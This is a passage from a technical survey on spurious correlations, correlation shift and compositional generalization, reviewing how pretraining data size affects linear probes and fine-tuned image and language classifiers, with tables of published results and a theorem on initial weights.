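A classifier's training data may include sketches and dogs but no sketches of dogs. Compositional generalization is the ability to handle such cases. It is closely related to correlation shift, because the individual features appear in the training data and only their combination is new.

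In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to recognise two properties of an image, such as colour and shape. If each property has $n$ possible values, there are $n^2$ combinations. The training data included only $k$ combinations for each value, and the test data contained the rest.

A test of dataset size set $n$ to 3 and $k$ to 1 and increased the number of images fourfold, from 7,500 to 30,000 on two of the datasets. Accuracy was nearly perfect on familiar combinations but still fell by 60–80% on new ones.

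Setting $k$ = 1 makes the test especially hard because each colour appears with only one shape in training, so a network can predict both properties of every training image from colour alone. At test time, the same colours appear with different shapes, which is an extreme correlation shift. More images of the same pairings can't show which property is the colour and which is the shape. The result shows that size alone can't correct a perfect correlation in the training data, but it is weaker evidence about the imperfect correlations in ordinary photographs.

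On most datasets, accuracy on new combinations was near chance when training covered less than 10% of the combinations, 60–80% when it covered 25–75%, and above 90% when it covered more than 75%. Adding values for each property also helped, even with the number of images fixed.

The networks that generalized well had features with a simple structure. The feature vector of an image was close to a sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape:

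$$f(\text{colour}, \text{shape}) \approx u_{\text{colour}} + v_{\text{shape}}.$$

If this holds exactly, a linear probe can handle a blue square without having seen one, because

$$f(\text{blue}, \text{square}) = f(\text{blue}, \text{circle}) + f(\text{red}, \text{square}) - f(\text{red}, \text{circle}).$$

The probe computes weighted sums of the features, so its scores for these three familiar combinations determine its score for the new one. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to get all the others right, provided the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations would be enough.

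Frozen features from public encoders only partly have this structure. Uselis and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 networks, one pretrained with ImageNet labels and one with the self-supervised method DINO, and larger encoders from DINOv2 and CLIP. They estimated the vectors from two combinations per value and used them to classify the remaining combinations. On every dataset, the best encoder exceeded 90% accuracy for at least one property, but no encoder was accurate for every property. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape.

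Uselis and colleagues also trained probes on the frozen features, some linear and some with one or two extra layers. All the pretrained encoders did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and all improved when the probe's training data covered more combinations. The results are somewhat optimistic because the test data was used to choose the best version of each model. The encoders also differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison can't show whether a larger pretraining dataset makes features more additive. A larger dataset doesn't necessarily cover all combinations. Many plausible adjective-noun combinations, such as "melted apple", are rare or absent in the 400 million pairs of LAION-400M.

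Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested combinations of object and style. They trained CLIP models on datasets of comparable size, made up mostly of natural photographs plus different mixtures of clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. They then evaluated the models zero-shot on sketches of a fixed group of test classes, with all the DomainNet classes as possible answers.

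| Images in the pretraining data | Accuracy on sketches of the test classes |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Photographs and the four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, with sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The same, with sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
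| The four other styles and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

A greater variety of styles raised accuracy by about ten points even when the model had never seen a sketch. But adding sketches of only some DomainNet classes lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model learned to predict these classes from sketch style, because every sketch in training showed one of them. When they instead used sketches of classes that weren't possible answers in the test, accuracy rose by about eight points with few styles and nine with many.

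The added sketches probably turned style into a spurious feature. New pretraining images can create or break a misleading correlation, depending on which combinations of class and style they include. These models were tested zero-shot, so a linear probe trained on suitable sketches might still recover the right classes from the same features.

Models failed on quick drawings, which are very rough sketches, even after training on all the other styles. Kempf and colleagues found that the networks processed these drawings differently from other images and used few of the same internal features for both. The main results held with two other collections of photographs and captions, two other image encoders and a different training objective. Training on more varied styles also increased the effective robustness of ordinary supervised classifiers, though they remained less robust than CLIP.

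### Gains from size alone

The experiments below come closest to changing only the number of pretraining images. None of them trains linear probes on encoders pretrained on datasets of different sizes and compares in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on the same task. The studies with frozen features measure accuracy on new tasks, while those that measure effective robustness use full fine-tuning or zero-shot classification.

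| Study | Distinct pretraining images | Adaptation | Effect of more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramanujan and colleagues | 5,000 to 150,000, ImageNet or iNaturalist | Full fine-tuning | Effective robustness rose on iWildCam |
| Andreassen and colleagues | Fractions of about 300 million, JFT | Full fine-tuning | Peak effective robustness rose, then levelled off |
| Ramanujan and colleagues | 10 to 100 million, LAION | Zero-shot | No clear change in effective robustness |
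| Nguyen and colleagues | 15 to 30 million, YFCC and LAION in equal parts | Zero-shot | No clear change in effective robustness |
| Harun and colleagues | 10,000 to 70,000, ImageNet-100 | Linear probes | Accuracy on other datasets rose, but the share retained in the last layer did not |
| Hammoud and colleagues | 5,000 to 50,000, CIFAR-100 | Linear probes | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose |
| Hammoud and colleagues | About 98,000 to 98 million, YFCC | Linear probes | Accuracy on ImageNet levelled off |
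| Uselis and colleagues | 7,500 to 30,000, with one combination per value | None; trained on the task itself | A large accuracy gap remained on new combinations |

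## Controlled experiments on the size of text pretraining corpora

Experiments on language models provide the clearest evidence that more pretraining data can make a classifier rely less on a spurious feature. In one set of experiments, models pretrained on more words needed fewer counterexamples in the downstream data to stop relying on a misleading cue. However, these models were fully fine-tuned. Probes on their frozen features show only that the useful features were present, often long before fine-tuned classifiers relied on them.

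### Tasks that two features can solve

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 tasks in which a model can predict the training labels equally well from a linguistic feature, such as the form of the main verb, or from a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the". In the task below, the correct label is 1 if the main verb is in the "-ing" form.

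| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No | 1 |
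| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes | 0 |

Every sentence has an "-ing" verb, so a classifier has to identify the main verb to apply the linguistic rule. A classifier that does this gets all the test sentences right, while one that looks for "the" gets them all wrong, because the word goes with label 1 in training and label 0 in the test. The correlation shift between training and test data for the presence of "the" is therefore 1, the maximum.

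Warstadt and colleagues measured each classifier's choice with the Matthews correlation between its predictions and the correct test labels. If both labels are equally common, in the data and in the predictions, this score is

$$\mathrm{LBS} = 2a - 1,$$

where $a$ is test accuracy. A score of 1 means that the classifier always follows the linguistic feature, −1 means that it always follows the surface feature, and 0 means that it favours neither.

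They used RoBERTa, a text encoder trained to predict hidden words. They pretrained three models at each of four sizes, from 1 million to 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books, and added the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fully fine-tuned all 13 models on each task. In some runs, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples, in which the two features disagree and the label matches the linguistic one.

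| Pretraining words | Feature followed without counterexamples | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic feature took over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Mostly surface | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | Mostly surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Mostly surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Mostly surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Linguistic overall, but often surface | Already partly at 0% |

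The results also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case. When title case competed with irregular past-tense verbs, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples in 10,000 sentences to classify sentences by the verbs. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

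The comparison between 100 million and 1 billion words is the best controlled. These six models share an architecture and a mixture of sources. Two models at each size also had matching batch sizes and step limits, so longer training probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Results for the smallest and largest corpora are harder to interpret, because the models trained on 1 million words have only 45 million parameters, compared with 125 million for the rest, while RoBERTa-base was trained for much longer and its data also included news and web pages.

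### Features present but not used

A classifier might rely on the surface feature because the encoder doesn't represent main verbs. To test this, Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on control tasks with only one useful feature. Most models scored near the maximum, even on sentences built from new templates, though models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did badly on two of the four linguistic features. The main analysis excluded runs that failed the controls. In the remaining runs, the model could learn the linguistic feature but often didn't use it when a surface feature also worked.

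Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, tested the same models with frozen features. They trained small neural networks, not linear classifiers, to extract properties such as parts of speech and grammatical relations. Models that were pretrained on fewer than 20 million words achieved about 90% of the possible improvement over random features, and the gains had nearly stopped by 100 million. Performance on a test of common-sense reasoning, however, improved substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. When the models were fully fine-tuned on broader language-understanding tasks, accuracy rose fastest above 1 billion words of pretraining.

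Together, the two studies suggest that an encoder can represent a grammatical feature after pretraining on tens of millions of words, but may need billions before a fine-tuned classifier relies on that feature over a surface cue. Neither team trained probes on the ambiguous tasks, so the probe results don't show which feature a classifier on frozen features would have used, or whether that would have changed with corpus size.

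How easily a classifier can extract each feature may help explain which one a model relies on. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured this as the number of bits needed to communicate a feature's values to someone who has the model's representations, with fewer bits meaning easier extraction. Across 20 pairs of features, models needed fewer counterexamples when the useful feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. For BERT, an older encoder similar to RoBERTa, the rank correlation was −0.82. A larger corpus could therefore help by making useful features easier to extract, even if they were already present. Zhang and colleagues found some signs of this at large corpus sizes, but not on every task. Lovering and colleagues let the model's weights change while measuring extractability, so their results don't apply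 directly to frozen features.

Later models show a similar but less regular effect of corpus size. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports on a competition to pretrain models on 10 million or 100 million words. Most scores on the ambiguous tasks were negative, and comparable models usually but not always scored higher with the larger corpus. Some changes in architecture also raised scores considerably. In *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023), one training method gave an overall score of 27.7 with 100 million words and −9.7 with 10 million.

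### Counterexamples in the downstream data

Real datasets usually contain some counterexamples to their spurious correlations, and pretrained models seem to depend on them. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. When the two sentences share many words, the first usually implies the second, so word overlap is a spurious feature. The HANS test set includes pairs where this shortcut fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists".

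Tu and colleagues also used QQP, a collection of question pairs that a model must classify as paraphrases or not. The corresponding test, PAWS, contains pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings.

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | None | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
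| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

On HANS, RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT at both model sizes. The improvement was larger than on MNLI, but RoBERTa's training procedure also differed from BERT's, so the extra text may not account for all of the improvement. On PAWS, pretraining brought little or no improvement.

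To find the source of the HANS gains, Tu and colleagues looked for similar pairs in MNLI. Among its 393,000 training examples, 727 were counterexamples in which the first sentence contained every word of the second but did not imply it. They ranked all the pairs in which the first sentence did not imply the second by word overlap, then removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. As a control, they removed the same number of training examples at random.

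Removing random examples left HANS accuracy unchanged, but removing high-overlap examples lowered it sharply. Once those removals reached 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models did no better than guessing, like the model without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Pretraining had therefore helped the models learn from a few counterexamples, but without any, most of them still relied on word overlap.

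A second experiment gave a similar result for PAWS. Training BERT-base on several related datasets at once raised its accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP reduced that accuracy to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples reduced it only to 44.3%. Removing the 727 counterexamples from MNLI, an additional dataset, lowered accuracy no more than removing random examples did, so the improvement depended on counterexamples from the task's own dataset, QQP.

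Task difficulty may explain why these findings differ from those of Warstadt and colleagues, whose 30-billion-word model sometimes ignored a surface cue even without any counterexamples. Identifying a main verb takes some grammar, while judging whether one sentence implies another also takes knowledge of word meanings and the world. More pretraining data may be enough to change which feature a model uses on the simpler task but not on the harder one.

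Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, edited surface patterns out of MNLI examples while preserving their meaning, then checked whether the predictions of fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa changed. BERT used nine of the ten candidate patterns as shortcuts, while RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, still used six.

### Effects on ordinary test sets

Needing fewer examples to learn a task does not always make a model more robust. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared the effective robustness of RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They fully fine-tuned each model on different amounts of downstream data.

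Models with more pretraining data always needed fewer downstream examples to reach a given accuracy. Their average effective robustness also rose on natural language inference and on classifying reviews as positive or negative. It changed little on finding answers to questions in a passage, although it rose on one test of biomedical questions.

This is some of the best evidence that a larger pretraining dataset can increase effective robustness, because the models share an architecture. However, it doesn't test correlation shift specifically, because the test sets differed from the training data in topic, style and length as well as in any spurious correlations.

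### Probes on recent language models

Newer models are pretrained on trillions of tokens, and researchers often train linear probes on their frozen features, the activations at each layer. These probes can be nearly perfect in distribution and still fail elsewhere. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained probes to separate true from false statements that did not contain "not". At layer 4, the probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, was nearly perfect on similar statements but close to 0 on negated ones, where it almost always ranked the false statement higher.

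This is close to a pure correlation shift, since the same feature values went with opposite labels. In the middle layers, the probes transferred well to negated statements. Correlation shift can therefore vary greatly between layers of one encoder, even when the pretraining data is the same.

Further training after pretraining can also change how well probes transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B reached an in-distribution AUROC above 0.95. Probes for five kinds of truth transferred well to one another, but a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on them. Probes transferred much better between these kinds of truth and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in base models than in chat-trained models. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different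 tasks often use nearly perpendicular directions and transfer only when their directions are similar.

Some probes rely partly on surface cues. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests using models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The probes wrongly flagged between 29% and 42% of the requests in a test set of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Probes can also perform poorly on long documents and multi-turn conversations, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes.

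None of these studies varies corpus size. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) makes the simplest comparison, between pretrained and random weights. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 1.0 with the pretrained weights and 0.50 to 0.58 with random ones. Pretraining clearly produced the useful features, but the probes were trained and tested on data from the same dataset, so the result doesn't measure out-of-distribution transfer.

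Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining, addresses the question more directly. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained linear probes on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, spanning about 76 billion tokens of pretraining. One probe separated sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from sentences such as "She greeted the woman". Its accuracy reached about 95% after roughly a ninth of this training and then barely changed.

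A harder task used the same action in both sentences, such as lying to protect someone or to humiliate him. Probes first exceeded 60% accuracy on it at step 5,000, compared with step 1,000 for the easier task. Reblitz-Richardson also found that probes transferred to a type of sentence that was missing from their training data and shared almost none of its distinguishing words, which suggests that the features encoded more than individual words. Later checkpoints had more data and more training steps, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

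Progress between checkpoints can also be erratic. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave OLMo3-32B arithmetic questions whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a question that broke the pattern. Accuracy on the last question was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while ordinary benchmark accuracy stayed stable. More tokens and larger models made correct answers more frequent overall, but comparing just two checkpoints could have suggested a large gain or loss. These tests used prompts and fine-tuning, so probes might not show the same swings.

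The content of a pretraining dataset can matter even when its size is fixed. Li (*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, 2026) pretrained small models on two artificial datasets of 50,000 sequences each. The first had more regular patterns to learn, and the second had more patterns relevant to the downstream task. With frozen features, the second dataset gave higher out-of-distribution accuracy in two of three runs. The comparison is somewhat uneven because most labels in the first dataset were random. When Li used only examples with informative labels, the second dataset did better in all three runs.

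### How far the text results apply to images

The difference between having a feature and using it should matter for image encoders too. A probe that could use either the animal or the grass is like a text classifier that could use either the verb or "the". A few photographs of animals on snow might therefore help more than a much larger pretraining dataset.

The amounts of data don't carry over from text to images, since no number of images is obviously equivalent to a billion words. The effect of adding data could also differ. Grammatical features help a model predict hidden words, so more text may strengthen the features that the ambiguous tasks require. When a model predicts captions or hidden parts of images, features of backgrounds can help as well as features of objects, because certain objects and backgrounds tend to occur together. More images with the same pattern might strengthen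 both kinds of features. This would fit Gairola and colleagues' zero-shot comparison, in which more image-text pairs did not narrow the gap between typical and atypical scenes.

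## Experiments that separate spurious correlations from unfamiliar inputs

In the text experiments, pretraining mainly helped classifiers learn from a few counterexamples to a misleading cue. Image experiments had similar results. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) found that pretraining helps fully fine-tuned models handle unfamiliar images but does little to stop them from relying on spurious features. They conclude that neither more pretraining data nor larger models can overcome biases in the downstream data.

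The evidence is fairly strong for full fine-tuning but much weaker for frozen features. The theorem doesn't cover frozen encoders, and in a separate test of linear probes on coloured digits, better pretraining could improve the results very little.

### In-support and out-of-support shifts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a distribution shift "in-support" if every new input could reasonably have come from the training distribution. In their example, 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and the new data reverse this pattern. This shift is in-support because the training photographs already include every combination of animal and setting. A shift is "out-of-support" if some new inputs could not reasonably have come from the training distribution, such as night photographs when all the training photographs show daylight.

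In-support shift corresponds closely to correlation shift, and out-of-support shift to diversity shift. But in-support shift is broader than correlation shift because it also includes changes in how common each class is, which the definition of correlation shift excludes, and changes in how common each kind of photograph is.

### A theorem about initial weights

To explain why pretraining might help with only one type of shift, Cohen-Wang and colleagues analyse a linear classifier. It has weights $w$ and predicts the label +1 if $w^\top x$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to minimise the logistic loss,

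$$L_{\mathrm{ref}}(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x}\right),$$

where the sum runs over the training examples. Pretraining affects only the starting weights, $w_{\mathrm{init}}$.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the training inputs lie in a subspace $W_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that is smaller than the whole input space, so the training data lack some kind of variation. Second, the loss has a minimum, which is not the case if some choice of weights separates the two classes perfectly. With a suitable step size, the final weights are then

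$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\mathrm{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\mathrm{init}}.$$

The first term depends only on the training data and lies inside $W_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The second is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to $W_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The proof has three main steps:

1. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so every update lies inside $W_{\mathrm{ref}}$.
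2. The part of the weights perpendicular to $W_{\mathrm{ref}}$ therefore never changes.
3. Inside $W_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point.

Suppose a classifier has to tell animals (+1) from vehicles (−1) using two features. The first, $x_1$, is 1 for a grass background and −1 for snow. In training, 90% of the photographs with grass show animals and 90% of those with snow show vehicles. The second feature, $x_2$, is 1 for eyes shining in the dark, −1 for headlights and 0 in daylight. All the training photographs were taken in daylight, so $x_2$ is always 0 during training.

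Training always brings the first weight to $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2, and leaves the second unchanged. The table compares three sets of starting weights. In the night photographs, each background appears equally often with animals and with vehicles.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Accuracy in daylight, backgrounds reversed | Accuracy at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), no pretraining | (2.2, 0) | 10% | 50% |
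| (−1, 3), helpful pretraining | (2.2, 3) | 10% | 100% |
| (1, −3), harmful pretraining | (2.2, −3) | 10% | 0% |

Pretraining does not affect how well the model does on the daylight photographs, but it fully determines how well the model does on the night ones, so it can help or harm there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a real case of harm from work by Salman and colleagues. A model pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, was still highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no such class. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 was not highly sensitive to them.

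### Four artificial shifts

Deep networks are not linear classifiers, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on modified versions of ImageNet. They created two shifts of each type.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Class frequency | 500 classes make up 20% of the images, the other 500 make up 80% | The proportions are reversed | In-support |
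| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

They trained an image transformer, ViT-B/32, from scratch on each training set, and used its accuracy at different points in training to fit the baseline for effective robustness. They then fully fine-tuned CLIP and AugReg, two pretrained models with the same architecture. In some runs they trained a linear probe first, or started CLIP from its zero-shot classifier.

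The pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on the unseen tint and the flip, but almost none on the spurious tint or the change in class frequency. Starting from a probe or a zero-shot classifier did not help with those last two shifts, which are both in-support. Only the spurious tint tests correlation shift, since the class-frequency shift involves no misleading feature.

Changing the strength of the spurious correlation gave the same result except when 90% of the training images had their class's tint. In that case, pretrained models had higher effective robustness, perhaps because randomly tinted images were so rare that they were almost unfamiliar. Pretraining may have helped the models learn more from these few counterexamples, which is how Tu and colleagues explained the gains of pretrained language models.

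A pretrained model with no effective robustness can still be more accurate on both distributions, like probe B in the first section. The experiment also compares only two pretrained models with models that had no pretraining, so it doesn't show the effect of pretraining dataset size.

### Natural shifts of ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also compared 55 published models that were pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. On ImageNet-V2, the highest effective robustness of any pretrained model was 1.80 points, although the largest model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on a dataset of 2 billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet-Sketch, some of the same models had substantial effective robustness.

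The linear probes on DINOv2 and DINOv3 had similarly low effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, so freezing the encoder does not seem to change the result on this test.

It's less clear that spurious correlations are the reason. Real shifts usually mix familiar and unfamiliar images, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues divided three test sets into two parts. They fine-tuned a large CLIP model to distinguish ImageNet photographs from the images in each test set, and used its output to estimate

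$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{shift}}(x)} = \frac{p(\mathrm{ref}\mid x)}{p(\mathrm{shift}\mid x)} \cdot \frac{p(\mathrm{shift})}{p(\mathrm{ref})}.$$

The in-support part contains the images that are at least 0.2 times as likely under the ImageNet distribution as under the distribution of the test set.

| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
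|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Very low on both parts |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Much higher on the out-of-support part |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Much higher on the out-of-support part |

The results for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R support the theory. The out-of-support images were harder, which leaves more room for improvement, but the difference remained large after Cohen-Wang and colleagues reweighted the images so that the in-support and out-of-support parts matched in difficulty. However, the in-support parts are small. With 162 images, the standard error of one model's accuracy can be almost 4 points.

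ImageNet-V2 fits the theory less well. The method classified 81% of its images as out-of-support, yet pretraining hardly helped with them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-V2 looks so much like ImageNet that unfamiliar images are not the main problem, and that its photographs may be more difficult. If so, the 1.80-point maximum is evidence that pretraining doesn't solve every problem, but not that it fails to fix spurious correlations.

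Ye and colleagues estimated more correlation shift (0.21) than diversity shift (0.06) in ImageNet-R, but the CLIP-based method classified 98% of the dataset's images as out-of-support. They used eight features from a small network, and a large CLIP model can probably detect many more differences between two sets of images. Whether an image counts as unfamiliar therefore depends partly on the network used for the comparison.

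### Removing the correlation from the downstream data

If pretraining helps mainly with unfamiliar inputs, developers could rely on it to handle them and use a small downstream dataset without the spurious correlation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by training models to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. About 24% of the women in CelebA are blond but only 2% of the men, so gender is a spurious feature. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across groups defined by label and spurious feature (here blond women, other women, blond men and other men).

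Fully fine-tuning CLIP on the CelebA training data gave high overall accuracy but little effective robustness compared with models trained from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then made a dataset of only 64 images from 32 photographs of women, using an image editor to change blond hair to brown or black, and other hair colours to blond. They kept only the changes inside the hair region, so everything else, including age, gender and hairstyle, was the same for both labels.

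CLIP was more robust after fine-tuning on these 64 images than after fine-tuning on the full dataset, and its overall accuracy was also high. Models trained from scratch on edited images were robust too, but they needed many more such images to reach similar accuracy. Although the small dataset contained no men, CLIP transferred to men better than the models trained from scratch did. A simpler dataset of 64 unedited photographs, half of blond women and half of other women, also worked, but less well.

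Some of this robustness may come from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, where fine-tuning started. Each batch contained all 64 images, so 16 passes over the data updated the weights only 16 times. The model may therefore have stayed close to the zero-shot classifier, which had never learned CelebA's link between gender and hair colour.

Another experiment suggests that pretraining and methods for removing bias correct different errors. The task was to classify satellite images from 2016 and 2017 after training on images from 2002 to 2012, with images grouped by region of the world. Pretraining improved effective robustness, as did retraining the last layer on balanced data, and combining the two improved it most. The two methods mostly helped classify different images correctly.

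An artificial version of this test, with tinted and padded CIFAR-10 images, gave a less clear result. The two methods corrected errors on more of the same images than in the original test, perhaps because every test image had both an unreliable tint and an unfamiliar border. Combining the methods gave the highest accuracy on the shifted images but not the highest effective robustness.

### What changes with a frozen encoder

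The theorem assumes that the inputs $x$ are fixed and that pretraining changes only the starting weights. But for a linear probe, $x$ is the encoder's feature vector, which pretraining determines. Pretraining can therefore change $w^*_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the part of the solution that, under the theorem's assumptions, depends only on the training data. So the theorem doesn't rule out that pretraining helps a linear probe under an in-support shift.

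Suppose two frozen encoders both record the background of every photograph correctly. The background matches the label in 90% of the training photographs and 10% of the test photographs, and both labels are equally common. Encoder A records the object's shape correctly in 80% of the photographs, and encoder B in 99%. If errors in shape are unrelated to the background, the best probe gives each feature a weight of $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is the share of training photographs in which that feature matches the label.

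| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on background | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Weight on shape | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| In-distribution accuracy | 90% | 99% |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy | 10% | 99% |
| Feature correlation shift, $F_{\mathrm{cor}}$ | 0.58 | 0.05 |

Whenever background and shape disagree, the probe follows the background with encoder A and the shape with encoder B. The downstream data are the same, and encoder B still represents the background. Encoder B's features have much less correlation shift because its shape feature is accurate, so the background adds little information about the label.

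If a larger pretraining dataset made shape features this much more accurate, it would reduce both correlation shift and the probe's reliance on the background. The example shows only that this is possible. Even then, effective robustness might not increase, since ordinary models with 99% in-distribution accuracy might do just as well on the shifted photographs.

The theorem is less favourable to probes on unfamiliar inputs. A probe usually starts with weights at or near zero, so it ignores any feature that doesn't vary in its training data. In the earlier example, it would never learn to use shining eyes. A frozen encoder would help with night photographs only if it represented animals at night with the same features that identify them by day.

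Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that models kept more robustness when fine-tuning changed the encoder less. When they started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier and used a very low learning rate or few passes over the data, the model kept substantial effective robustness even with the spurious tint, but was less accurate on both distributions. This may not hold for a linear probe, which still learns from the biased data even though its encoder is frozen.

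### Linear probes on coloured digits and faces

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* tests three CLIP encoders and EVA, which has a billion parameters, by training linear probes on their frozen features. Besides PACS and Office-Home, the paper includes two tests with spurious correlations. In Colored MNIST, the task is to sort handwritten digits into two classes, and the spurious feature is whether the digit is red or green. In the CelebA task, the label is whether a person has no beard, and the spurious feature is whether the person wears a hat.

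| Model | Colored MNIST | CelebA, beards and hats | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 baseline, in distribution | 86.6% | 83.6% | 96.3% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-50 baseline, out of distribution | 51.5% | 52.0% | 85.5% | 66.5% |
| Probe on CLIP ResNet-50, out of distribution | 48.9% | 55.8% | 64.1% | 48.3% |
| Probe on CLIP ViT-B, out of distribution | 52.2% | 54.8% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
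| Probe on CLIP ViT-L, out of distribution | 52.5% | 53.8% | 98.4% | 88.3% |
| Probe on EVA, out of distribution | 51.3% | 53.6% | 98.7% | 90.7% |

The large encoders helped far more with new styles than with spurious correlations (see the first section). Pretraining data can't explain all of the gains on new styles, because the three CLIP encoders learned from the same image-text pairs, yet their accuracy on PACS ranged from 64.1% to 98.4%. Their architecture and size must account for much of that difference.

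The Colored MNIST scores need more care because the test's design almost determines them. The dataset has three environments, in which colour matches the label for 90%, 80% and 10% of the images. Each probe trains on two environments and is tested on the third, and the reported score averages the three tests. A random 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so even if an encoder recognised every digit, the digit's shape would match the label only 75% of the time.

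The same formula gives the best weights for such an encoder. Shape gets a weight of $\log(0.75/0.25)$, or about 1.1. If the two training environments are the same size, the weight on colour depends on how often colour matches the label, on average, across them.

| Colour matches label in test | Colour matches label in training | Weight on colour | Probe follows | Expected accuracy | ResNet-50 baseline |
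|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | −0.2 | Shape | 75% | 71.7% |
| 80% | 50% | 0 | Shape | 75% | 72.9% |
| 10% | 85% | 1.7 | Colour | 10% | 10.0% |
| Average | | | | 53.3% | 51.5% |

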